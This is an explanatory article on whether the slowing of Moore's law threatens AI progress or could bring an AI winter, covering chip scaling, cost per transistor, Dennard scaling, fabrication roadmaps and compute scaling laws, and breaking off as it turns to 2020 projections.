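# Whether the slowdown of Moore's law threatens AI progress and could bring a new AI winter

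## The argument that slower chips would end AI's advance

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. For half a century this growth made computing steadily cheaper, which benefited artificial intelligence (AI). By the late 2010s chip makers were struggling to keep up the pace, while AI was having a run of famous successes. AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in July 2019 researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University unveiled Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker. Around 2019 and 2020 several researchers and commentators warned that AI could not keep advancing on chips that improved so slowly. Some expected an AI winter, a period of years when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply.

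### Chips, neural networks and compute

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch with two states, on (1) and off (0). A chip is a thin piece of silicon that holds up to billions of transistors, wired together. For decades the cost of making a chip depended little on how many components it held, so Moore's law was as much about cost as about the number of components. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, found that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) explains that, in practice, a manufacturer could each year build last year's device for less money or a more powerful one for the same money. People in almost every field came to write more complex programs and to count on the next chips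 to run them, though no law of physics guaranteed that chips would keep improving.

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are programs that use a very large number of adjustable values to turn an input (such as a picture) into an output (such as a label for it). An algorithm sets these values during training by measuring the error in the network's output for each example and adjusting the values slightly to reduce it. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) gives the standard example of a network that learns to sort pictures on its own from thousands of images, some labelled "cat" and others "no cat". Deep learning, which produced AlphaGo, is the training of networks with many layers.

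Training a large AI model can take trillions of floating-point operations every second for weeks, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and the total number of operations is the system's compute. Many of the operations do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs many at once suits the work much better than an ordinary processor. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is such a chip. CSET's *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, put the advantage of these specialised chips at tens to thousands of times.

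### Who raised the alarm

Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, warned of "peak AI" in *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (Mind Matters, 2019). The site belongs to a centre that professes "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Holloway was arguing against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts machines that improve themselves without limit. He observed that the basic methods of AI were decades old. Backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, came out of 1960s control theory, and the convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, dates from the 1980s. He attributed the recent gains to GPUs and data from the internet.

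Holloway then turned to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a dataset X holds some information about a quantity Y, no processing of X can increase it: I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X), where f is the processing and I is the shared information. He reasoned that a better AI therefore needs more data, and that where data are unlimited, the bottleneck is how fast machines can process them. That speed depends on Moore's law. Transistors cannot shrink forever, and because the growth is exponential, it could hit the physical limit rather suddenly. AI improvements would then stop, or bring in too little to justify further investment. Holloway called this point "peak AI".

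The theorem is sound, but Holloway relied on it too heavily. It caps the information in a fixed dataset, but not how much of that information a particular method extracts, so a better method can extract more with the same data and chips. Holloway's conclusion also applied only "insofar as AI advances have been due to Moore's law".

Jérôme Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, said of the growing need for compute at a conference in July 2019 that "this is keeping me up at night", and that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment (VentureBeat, 2019). He cited an OpenAI analysis which found that the compute behind the leading systems had grown tenfold each year since 2012. He thought more compute still brought gains, but that they would come more slowly "because you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". By December, he was saying that the cost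 of top experiments was rising tenfold a year, according to a Wired interview quoted in *Facebook VP* (Becker's Hospital Review). He said one experiment might already cost seven figures, but "nobody can afford" nine or ten, and so "at some point we're going to hit the wall".

Pesenti blamed the demand for compute in both statements, and the sentence about the end of Moore's law in the July report is the reporter's own. If compute grew tenfold a year, experiments would have become too expensive at nearly the same time whether or not Moore's law held. A doubling of transistors every two years is a gain of about 41 per cent a year. If chips had kept to that pace and every doubling had halved the price of computation, the bill would still have risen about sevenfold a year (10 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 7.1). An experiment costing $1 million would have become one costing $1 billion in about three and a half years.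 If chips had stopped improving altogether, it would have taken three years.

*Computing hardware. The cost of training machines is becoming a problem*, published in The Economist's Technology Quarterly in June 2020, reported that the compute needed for the most advanced models had risen 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, doubling about every three and a half months. Moore's law gives a factor of eight over six years, and many researchers thought it was slowing. The article cited an estimate of about $3 million to train one language system, which was affordable for Facebook but not for a small company.

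Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quoted another passage from the same issue, which said researchers were starting to wonder "whether the technology has hit a wall". But The Economist's *Artificial intelligence and its limits* (2020) classed the price of compute as a practical problem, like missing data and slow-moving organisations, that delays the adoption of AI without necessarily reducing its potential. It argued that the deeper problem was the algorithms, which coped badly with the unexpected.

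*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 1,058 papers and concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". It pointed out that much of the growth in compute came from running more machines for longer. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five or six days; in 2019 a successor called NoisyStudent took six days on roughly 1,000 of Google's own AI chips. When compute grows this way, costs rise about as fast. According to the paper, further progress would need far more efficient methods, but the researchers thought large improvements might be possible because existing systems used much more compute than the theoretical minimum.

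### The five premises

Together these statements and others like them make up an argument with five premises:

1. Chips improve more slowly than they used to.
2. AI progress needs ever more compute.
3. Neither money nor better methods can fill the gap.
4. The successes at Go and poker are therefore a peak, and a plateau follows, meaning a period of years in which AI systems gain little new ability.
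5. Disappointment then cuts funding, as it did before, and an AI winter sets in.

Few people stated all five premises. Holloway came closest, with the first two and a version of the fifth, but Holloway's essay leaves out Go and poker. Pesenti argued for the second premise and the half of the third that concerns money. Thompson and colleagues covered the first two and part of the third, but did not forecast an AI winter. The Economist accepted much of the first three and rejected the fifth.

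The first premise, that progress in chips was slowing, had the widest support. CSET described the slowdown as a lengthening of the time it takes to double transistor density, the number of transistors that fit on a given area. Mind Matters' *Is Moore's Law Over?* quoted David Rotman of MIT Technology Review, who credited Moore's law with fuelling the breakthroughs in AI and described its fading as "more a gradual decline than a sudden death". But the figure that matters to a company training AI is price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. If price-performance kept rising at its old rate on the chips that AI developers use, the premise would be true of transistors but would not support the argument's conclusion.

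VentureBeat's July report of Pesenti's talk included a counterexample to the claim that breakthroughs need a lot of compute. It pointed to Pluribus, announced the same day, as a system that relied less on compute, since its training took only $150 of cloud computing. Pluribus, one of the two supposed peaks, was therefore also evidence that a breakthrough could be cheap. One cheap success does not refute a general trend, but a long run of them would, as would a finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls quickly from year to year.

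Filip Piekniewski, a researcher who writes a sceptical blog on AI, predicted an AI winter for a different reason. In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he argued that extra compute helped very little, since image recognition had levelled off at about 100 times AlexNet's compute and more was of little use without far more data. If he is right, AI will stall, but slow chips will not be the cause.

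The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the fewest defenders. Many people doubted that spending could keep growing. In *Will Escalating Computational Costs Cause Another AI Winter?*, Curry (2020) expected improvements to become rarer and more expensive without a breakthrough on the scale of quantum computing, and suspected that even chips designed for AI might fall short within a few years. CSET judged in a later report that the growth in compute "cannot be sustained for long", because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused congestion between processors. But most of those who worried about computing power were hopeful about better methods. Pesenti wanted more software innovation and more careful use of existing hardware, Thompson and colleagues called for more efficient algorithms, and CSET thought more powerful AI was still possible.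 Only Holloway came close to ruling out better methods, insisting that they had hardly changed in decades.

Going by Pesenti's figures, we can test the financial half of the argument by seeing whether a company pays nine or ten figures for a single experiment and then does it again. On the rest of the argument, *The prospect of an AI winter* lists possible substitutes for smaller transistors, including higher factory yields, faster links between chips, fuller use of the hardware and better algorithms. These gains multiply, so several modest ones could combine into a large one.

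Piekniewski put the case for a peak most bluntly. He argued that DeepMind had shown nothing breathtaking since AlphaGo Zero, a later version of its Go program, and that even that had taken an "obscene amount of compute" and worked only for games. In January 2020 Brendan Dixon, a software architect, listed AlphaGo's victory among the milestones of the decade in Mind Matters (2020), alongside less heeded headlines about self-driving cars that were still far off. The BBC reported similar views that month in *Researchers*. Verena Rieser, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, spoke of "a general feeling of plateau", and Edward Grefenstette, a Facebook researcher who had worked at DeepMind, said the relevance of advances such as the one at Go had at times been overhyped. These reports described a mood, which can change with the next result. The claim of a peak is easier to test, because it fails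 if later systems master problems well beyond board and card games, especially problems for which no simulator can produce unlimited practice data.

A plateau in what AI systems can do would not necessarily cause a winter, which is a loss of funding. Investors might keep paying through a flat period, or lose patience while the systems were still improving. Holloway based the link on history, writing that past booms and busts had "generally speaking, been related to processor improvements or lack thereof". On that view, if Moore's law was over for good, the field might not recover from the next winter. Piekniewski compared the coming winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to happen but impossible to date.

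The Economist's *The future. Humans will add to AI's limitations* (2020) reviewed the same history, found that unmet expectations had caused the earlier cuts, and thought another winter unlikely. It predicted an "AI autumn" instead, like the slump in information technology after the dot-com crash, from which the industry recovered within a few years. The fifth premise would be weaker if the earlier winters had causes other than slow processors, or if AI kept its funding after a serious disappointment. A bad year on the stock market would not confirm the premise, since a winter is a sharp fall that lasts for years.

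## What has slowed in chip making and what has not

For decades, making transistors smaller improved five things at once: the number of transistors on a chip, their density, the cost of each one, the clock speed (how many steps the circuits take each second), and the energy used per operation. People call any of these trends Moore's law, which is one reason they disagree about whether it is dead. Clock speed stopped rising around 2005, and the cost per transistor seems to have stopped falling some years later. Density is still growing, but much more slowly than before. Transistor counts and energy efficiency are also still improving, partly through means other than shrinking transistors.

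### What Moore forecast

The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *The End of Moore's Law* that the graph in Moore's 1965 paper, "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits", has only four real data points, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in the years 1962 to 1965. Moore extended the line by ten years, with the count doubling every year, to about 65,000 components in 1975 (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536). Brooks judges that the forecast held up. Moore counted resistors and other parts as well as transistors, and people later narrowed the law to transistors.

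EmbeddedRelated, a site for engineers, quotes Moore calling reduced cost one of the big attractions of integrated circuits. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making and packaging it over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. So in any given year, there is a number of components per chip that makes the cost per component lowest, and Moore tracked that number. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic Scaling*, a set of slides from the Belgian chip research centre imec, attributes the slower forecast of 1975 to a second paper, "Progress in digital integrated electronics".

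With each generation, chip makers roughly doubled the number of components in a given area by cutting each component's length and width to about 71 per cent (1/√2). TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* describes an early era in which 30 per cent cuts in length doubled density and lowered the cost of a transistor by 20 to 30 per cent a year. The industry's shared planning document, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), still listed similar goals in *More Moore* (2016). Every two to three years, a new generation was to halve a circuit's area and the energy used per switch, and run over 30 per cent faster at the same energy. A wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, was to cost at most 30 per cent more. Even at that maximum, the same circuit would cost 35 per cent less, because it would use half the area (0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65).

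### Transistors per chip

*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) provides the newest evidence on transistor counts. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, spent about two years building a database of processors with colleagues at MIT. His graph shows the geometric mean of the number of transistors on a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, for each year from 1975 to 2025. The fitted line falls behind a doubling every two years, which would have multiplied the count by about 33 million over the fifty years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

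An average over each year's CPUs partly reflects the market, because companies won't build a bigger processor if they see no demand for it. The largest chips have grown faster than one might expect from that average. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, took the record for transistors in a GPU in late 2024 from an AMD chip with 153 billion transistors. The American company Cerebras turns an entire 300-millimetre wafer into a single processor with 4 trillion.

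A maker can fit more transistors on a chip without shrinking them by using more silicon, as Cerebras does in its processor. An ordinary chip cannot grow much larger, because a lithography machine, which prints the circuits with light, can expose only a limited area at once. The largest CPUs and GPUs have already reached that size, so designers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Each added piece costs money, so a rising transistor count no longer implies a falling price.

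### Density and the memory that stopped shrinking

Density is harder to follow because the names of manufacturing processes, or nodes, no longer refer to a length on the chip, as they once did. Nothing in N2, the 2-nanometre node, measures two nanometres, as Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains. Two real lengths, gate pitch and cell height, are a better guide. Gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring transistors' gates (the parts that turn them on and off), and at N2 it is about 48 nanometres. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, the small block of transistors from which designers assemble logic circuits, and at N2 it is about 132 nanometres. Gate pitch largely determines a cell's width, so the two lengths together give its area.

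The step from 5 nm to 3 nm was disappointing at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In early 2020 TSMC promised 70 per cent more density and 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed, according to SemiWiki's *Logic Leadership in the PPAC era*. The densest chips eventually gained about 35 per cent in density, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a blogger's review of their own 2021 forecast. TSMC tries to bring out a new node every two years, but Gwennap, in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, expected production chips in the second quarter of 2023, three years after 5 nm. At 35 per cent every three years, density takes about seven years to double.

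Much of the shortfall came from static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor that keeps data close to the circuits that need it. One bit of SRAM usually takes six transistors. The blogger cites the trade publication WikiChip Fuse, which found in 2023 that the SRAM cell in N3E, TSMC's revised 3 nm process, was identical to the one in N5, its 5 nm process, although logic circuits shrank between the two.

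If logic becomes 1.7 times as dense, as TSMC promised, but 37 per cent of a chip's area does not shrink, the new chip needs 0.63/1.7 + 0.37 = 0.74 of the old area, so its density rises by 35 per cent. A chip with more memory gains less. Designers of AI chips want large amounts of SRAM because fetching data from outside the chip is slow, so the stall in SRAM scaling affects them more than most.

SRAM has begun to shrink again, but only slightly. TSMC and Intel both claim 38 megabits per square millimetre for their next processes, an increase the blogger puts at just under 20 per cent. Charts from imec, reported in Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, show that the area of an SRAM cell fell steeply from 1998 to 2010 and has fallen far more slowly since.

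### Cost per transistor

The strongest version of the claim that Moore's law is over is about cost. Citing the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), Sarah Constantin writes in *The Transistor Cliff* that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm node, and has since risen to $2.16 at 3 nm. The article gives no unit for the $2.16. It cannot be the price of one transistor, since large chips hold billions of them, but it would be plausible as a price per billion.

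The claim that transistors have stopped getting cheaper goes back to at least 2014, when Zvi Or-Bach made it. He had an interest in the conclusion because he runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that promotes stacked chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors. In 2023, Milind Shah of Google supported the claim in a course at the chip conference IEDM, saying that "Transistor cost scaling (0.7X) stalled at 28 nm" and that the cost had been flat since. The 0.7 refers to the old rule that each generation cut the cost of a transistor to about 0.7 of its previous level.

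Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes Shah's graph as showing that the cost of 100 million transistors, relative to the cost at 28 nm, has stayed flat or even risen. PC Gamer's more skeptical *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* gives the unit as 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that carry out a logical step. The choice of unit hardly changes the graph's shape, because the graph shows a ratio. Inflation matters more, because if the figures aren't adjusted for it, a flat line still means a slow fall in real terms.

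Others disagreed at the time. In 2012 IBS projected that gates would cost more at 20 nm and 16/14 nm than at earlier nodes, but Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, wrote for the same firm that 10 nm showed a different pattern and could again bring large benefits. Intel engineer Vivek Singh presented a chart on which the cost per transistor kept falling, and fell even faster at 14 and 10 nm, though the 10 nm figure was still a forecast. Or-Bach (2015), in *Intel -- The Litmus Test*, asked whom the industry was supposed to believe.

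The reason for the stall is easier to establish than the exact figures. The cost of a transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. In the past, according to *Cost of transistors*, a wafer's cost rose little from one generation to the next while the number of gates on it doubled. Each wafer now goes through many more steps. SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020) attributes a rising number of masks, the stencils for each printed layer, to extra layers of wiring and more complex processes. IBS expected a 2 nm wafer to cost about $30,000 and chip costs to rise by around half from 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. It expected a 2 nm factory to cost about $28 billion, compared with about $20 billion for a 3 nm factory of similar capacity. If a wafer costs 50 per cent more, it must hold 50 per cent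 more working transistors to keep the cost of each one level.

The latest estimate, from Bajarin's *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), is that the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 at N5 to about $11 at A16, a TSMC process that follows N2. Bajarin writes that the cost had previously been flat with marginal improvements. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin is more confident in the upward slope than in the exact level. Large chips are also an unfavourable case, because they are more likely than small ones to contain a defect.

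Chip makers do not publish these costs, so all the numbers are estimated from models or prices. But a large buyer of chips, a market analyst and a promoter of a rival technology agree that the steep decline is over. The evidence is weaker on whether the cost stopped falling exactly at 28 nm or fell a little further after that.

### Dennard scaling, clock speed and energy

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not how fast they switch or how hot they get. Robert Dennard of IBM addressed speed and heat nine years after Moore's first paper. Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* summarises his result: as transistors shrink, the power they use per unit of area stays constant. The reasoning starts by dividing a transistor's length and width, the thickness of the insulating layer under its gate, and its voltage by a factor k greater than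 1. Because the voltage falls in proportion to the dimensions, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same.

1. The gate's capacitance, meaning the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. It changes by (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
2. The energy of one switching is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 1/k × 1/k² = 1/k³.
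3. The current falls to 1/k. The switching time is the charge (capacitance times voltage, now 1/k²) divided by the current, which gives 1/k. The clock can therefore run k times as fast.
4. Power is the energy of one switching times the number of switchings per second. Each transistor now uses 1/k³ × k = 1/k² of its former power.
5. Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit into the same space. Power per area is 1/k² × k² = 1, the same as before.

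With k = 1.41, a chip of the same size had twice the transistors, ran 41 per cent faster and gave off no more heat. Programs ran faster on each new generation of chips without changes to their code.

Voltage is the weak point. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current because some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier meant to stop them. The barrier's height depends on the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. Designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold, or the transistor switches too slowly. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, by up to a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts at room temperature. Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.28 volts, one step of k = 1.41, can therefore multiply the leakage by as much as a hundred. Thinner insulation also increased leakage, since electrons can tunnel through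 a layer only a few atoms thick.

By around 2005, leakage accounted for so much of a chip's power that designers could no longer lower the voltage at the old rate. The voltage has stayed at about 0.7 volts while transistor counts kept doubling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. The table below repeats the calculation with a fixed voltage, for one generation with k = 1.41.

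| Change over one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock 41% faster | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Energy per switching | × 0.35 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.41 |

If designers had kept raising clock speeds, heat per area would have doubled with each generation. They stopped, and Constantin notes that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. The exponential growth in clock speed ended suddenly, while transistor density was still growing steadily. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per area grows by 41 per cent with each generation if every transistor keeps switching, so designers also leave parts of a chip idle at any moment.

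Energy per operation has kept falling, because a smaller transistor has less capacitance even at the same voltage, but it falls more slowly than under Dennard's rule. Koomey's law, named after Jonathan Koomey, tracks the number of computations per joule. This trend "has begun to flag", according to an October 2026 analysis by MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). For AI chips, the blogger who reviewed the 2021 forecast got an estimate from the AI model Claude that operations per joule at a given number format had grown about 2.9-fold over four years, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. The estimate is rough, and the growth reflects better chip designs as well as better transistors.

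### The physical limits

In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), DeBenedictis, a specialist in supercomputers, compared several lower limits on the energy of an operation. The unit is kT, roughly the energy of random thermal motion, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant (not the k of Dennard's rule). The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing a bit must release energy on the order of 1 kT. Reliable switching takes more, between 40 and 100 kT, because heat can otherwise flip a switch by accident. The chance of this is roughly e raised to the power −E/kT, where E is the switching energy. At 40 kT the chance is about 4 in 10¹⁸, so a chip with 100 billion transistors and a billion steps a second would make several hundred errors every second. At 100 kT it would practically never make one.

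DeBenedictis put the end point of the industry's roadmap at about 50,000 kT per operation, including the energy to charge typical wires, which is at least 500 times the limit for reliable switching. MIT Technology Review estimated in 2026 that chips use less than a million times Landauer's minimum energy. In principle, therefore, energy use could fall a good deal before thermal noise became the limit. Much of the energy goes into moving signals along wires.

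Size is a tighter constraint than energy. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that heat would make gates shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres unreliable, and expects the industry to reach that length by 2030. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* is slower, with channels (the path along which current crosses a transistor) becoming shorter than 10 nanometres only at the A2 node, which imec expects around 2041. Channels that short must also be thin, or current leaks through the part farthest from the gate. But electrons move poorly in very thin silicon, so the transistor delivers too little current. imec proposes using a family of crystals that still conduct well in single layers less than a nanometre thick, but nobody mass-produces chips with them.

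Lithography sets a separate limit. The smallest detail a machine can print is roughly proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics collect. The Dutch company ASML makes the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Those with an aperture of 0.33 can print details as small as 13 nanometres. A newer type, called High-NA, has an aperture of 0.55 and can print details of 8 nanometres. By the same formula, an aperture of 0.75 would allow just under 6.

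At N2 the finest wires are 22 nanometres apart, centre to centre, so a line and the gap beside it are about 11 nanometres each. That is too fine for a single exposure at a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33, so a chip maker must spread the pattern over several exposures, each with its own mask, or buy a High-NA machine. Constantin reports that Paolo Gargini, the chair of the IRDS, expects photolithography to reach its limit around 2029. Wider apertures might postpone that date, but each machine would cost more.

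### Stacked transistors and power from the back

Chip makers plan to change the shape of the transistor, and later to stack transistors, to raise density with little further shrinking. From about the 14 nm node they used the FinFET, in which the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. At 2 nm the industry is moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. This gives the gate better control of the current, so less of it leaks. According to imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, designers can also reduce the height of the cell, and this type of transistor should last at least three generations.

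The planned successor to the gate-all-around transistor is the complementary FET, or CFET. Logic circuits need two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which today lie side by side with a gap between them. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so the gap no longer adds to the height of the cell, according to imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*. Intel's experiments reduced the area of logic circuits by 30 to 50 per cent. Mujtaba reports a density gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times over gate-all-around. In June 2026 IBM presented a prototype called NanoStack, with half the logic area of IBM's 2 nm process and a 40 per cent improvement in SRAM, according to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack*. If the SRAM gain carries over to production, it would end the stall in SRAM scaling, at least for one generation.

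Chip makers are also moving the power supply to the underside of the chip. At present electricity enters from the top and may pass through 15 or more layers of wiring before it reaches the transistors, which wastes energy and takes up space that signal wires could use. The new approach, called backside power delivery, lets cells sit closer together even though nothing in them has become smaller. Intel and TSMC each have a version, and imec considers it necessary for CFETs.

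imec set out its expectations for the next fifteen years in May 2026. After the A10 node, around 2030, the gate pitch stays at roughly 42 nanometres until the middle of the decade, as TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports, and the further gains come mostly from lower cells. (The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.) Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, describes this as a redefinition of Moore's law. The pitches and heights in the table are those that Always Be Curious and TrendForce report. Multiplying them gives the area of a cell, and from it the gain in density, which the last column compares with a doubling every two years.

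| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density, N2 = 1 | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 | 23–32 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 | 64 |

On these figures, logic density roughly triples in twelve years, or doubles about every seven, which is close to the pace of TSMC's 3 nm step. The calculation covers one layer of logic cells. imec also wants to stack whole layers of circuitry, using the most expensive process only for the logic that benefits from it and cheaper ones for memory and power control. This would put still more transistors above each square millimetre, but the manufacturer would have to make and pay for every layer.

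Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip already stacks blocks of logic on top of one another, which raised its density by 53.5 per cent to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to the news site 快科技 in *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). CFETs are further away. In mid-2026 imec thought they might arrive around 2033, but in November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said they would not be commercially viable until 2036. TSMC has shown a CFET test circuit of about a thousand transistors, but no company has announced a date for mass production.

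### Stalled or stretching out

The blogger's 2021 forecast, "Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress", argued that scaling had not yet stalled. It found that transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, with little deviation, and that physical limits left far more room for improvement than people assumed. At that rate, density would have tripled over the next four years, but the densest chips on sale gained about 35 per cent.

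In the review, the blogger conceded "a stark lack of progress" but noted that the starting point, Apple's M1 chip, was above the trend, and that TSMC's 2 nm process was already in volume production, although no products using it had come out. Density was below trend, but not by much more than it had often been before a major new node. The blogger still concluded that the evidence "certainly favours Moore hitting issues", and regretted missing how critical SRAM would be and counting on exotic memory technologies, most of which had gone quiet since 2021. The density of DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, grew faster than the blogger had expected, by about a factor of two per decade.

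The IRDS roadmap had planned for wires and gaps of 8 nanometres each in 2028, but now expects them in 2033. Scaling may have hit a plateau, or chip makers may have found easier ways to get the same result and postponed the harder one. The IRDS favours the second explanation and credits better packaging and the joint design of circuits and processes. The blogger recalls that the industry similarly put off EUV lithography for years by getting more out of older machines.

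Past predictions that Moore's law would end are a reason for caution. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported an analysis in the industry's 2015 roadmap that found shrinking transistors would no longer be economical after 2021. TSMC has since brought out two more nodes. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* took imec's 2025 plans as proof that Moore's law was "alive and kicking", but those plans put the 0.2 nm node in 2039, and a year later imec had moved it to 2041. In *Is Moore's law dead?*, imec writes that the law may be slowing in its traditional sense but is evolving. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper* (2026), industry analysts Wong, Koch and Chiang note that naysayers have often been wrong, but still write that improvements in scaling, power and cost "have slowed to a crawl".

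The cost per transistor has been flat or rising, which suggests that chip makers did not postpone finer wires only because they had cheaper ways to raise density. If they had, the cost should have kept falling. SRAM supports the same conclusion, since it barely shrank at a time when makers of AI chips would have paid well for more of it. So far, the other ways to raise density have replaced only part of what shrinking used to deliver.

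The first premise of the argument therefore holds for transistors. Their density grows at perhaps a third of its old rate, and they no longer get much cheaper. The dispute about what to call this is not very important for AI. Even if imec's plans succeed on time, logic density will only triple by 2038, which is far less than the tenfold yearly growth in compute that worried Pesenti.

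## How far AI progress depends on computing power

Pesenti's figure of tenfold yearly growth comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the compute used in the largest training runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, after growing at about the pace of Moore's law before then. Thompson and colleagues explain that neural networks used to grow in step with the hardware, so the cost of running them stayed roughly constant for decades.

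The steep trend in training compute ended at about the time OpenAI published it. A blog post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, adds later systems to OpenAI's graph. The compute used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when it would have doubled about ten times had the trend continued. Growth over the longer run has been slower than tenfold a year but still fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, a doubling about every six months.

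Measuring how a system's error changes as its compute rises helps show whether progress depends on compute. This is better evidence than growth in compute use alone, since developers may have bought more than they needed.

### What a scaling law implies

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its compute, its data or its size. For language models the error is the loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A common form is

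L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict every next word.

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.093 and put E, the loss that more compute cannot remove, at 1.9. A model with a loss of 2.9 therefore has a removable loss of 1.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, which lowers the total loss to 2.71. A second tenfold increase reduces the removable part to 0.65, and a third reduces it to 0.53. Each step removes 19 per cent of the remaining removable loss, so the absolute gains shrink from 0.19 to 0.16 to 0.13, while the compute required rises tenfold each time.

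To reduce the removable error from e₁ to e₂, a developer must multiply compute by (e₁/e₂)^(1/α). This multiple depends only on the ratio of the two errors, so equal proportional reductions always require the same multiple. With α at 0.093, each halving of the removable error takes about 1,700 times the compute. The multiple is very sensitive to α. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used different data, had found an α of 0.154, which would require only about 90 times the compute for each halving.

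Under a power law, slower growth in compute slows the progress that comes from added compute, but that progress would stop only if compute stopped growing. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the removable error falls by about 12 per cent a year at the lower exponent, compared with about 3 per cent if compute grows by 41 per cent a year, the old pace of Moore's law. The formula does not show how much a given fall in error improves practical ability.

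### The projections of 2020

Thompson and colleagues looked for such a relation in the results of 1,058 papers on five tasks: classifying images, locating objects in images, answering questions about a text, picking out names, and translating. They extracted the figures by hand, and many papers gave no details of the computing used. For the rest, they used two measures: the number of operations in a single pass through the network, and the "hardware burden", which is the number of processors times their speed times the training time.

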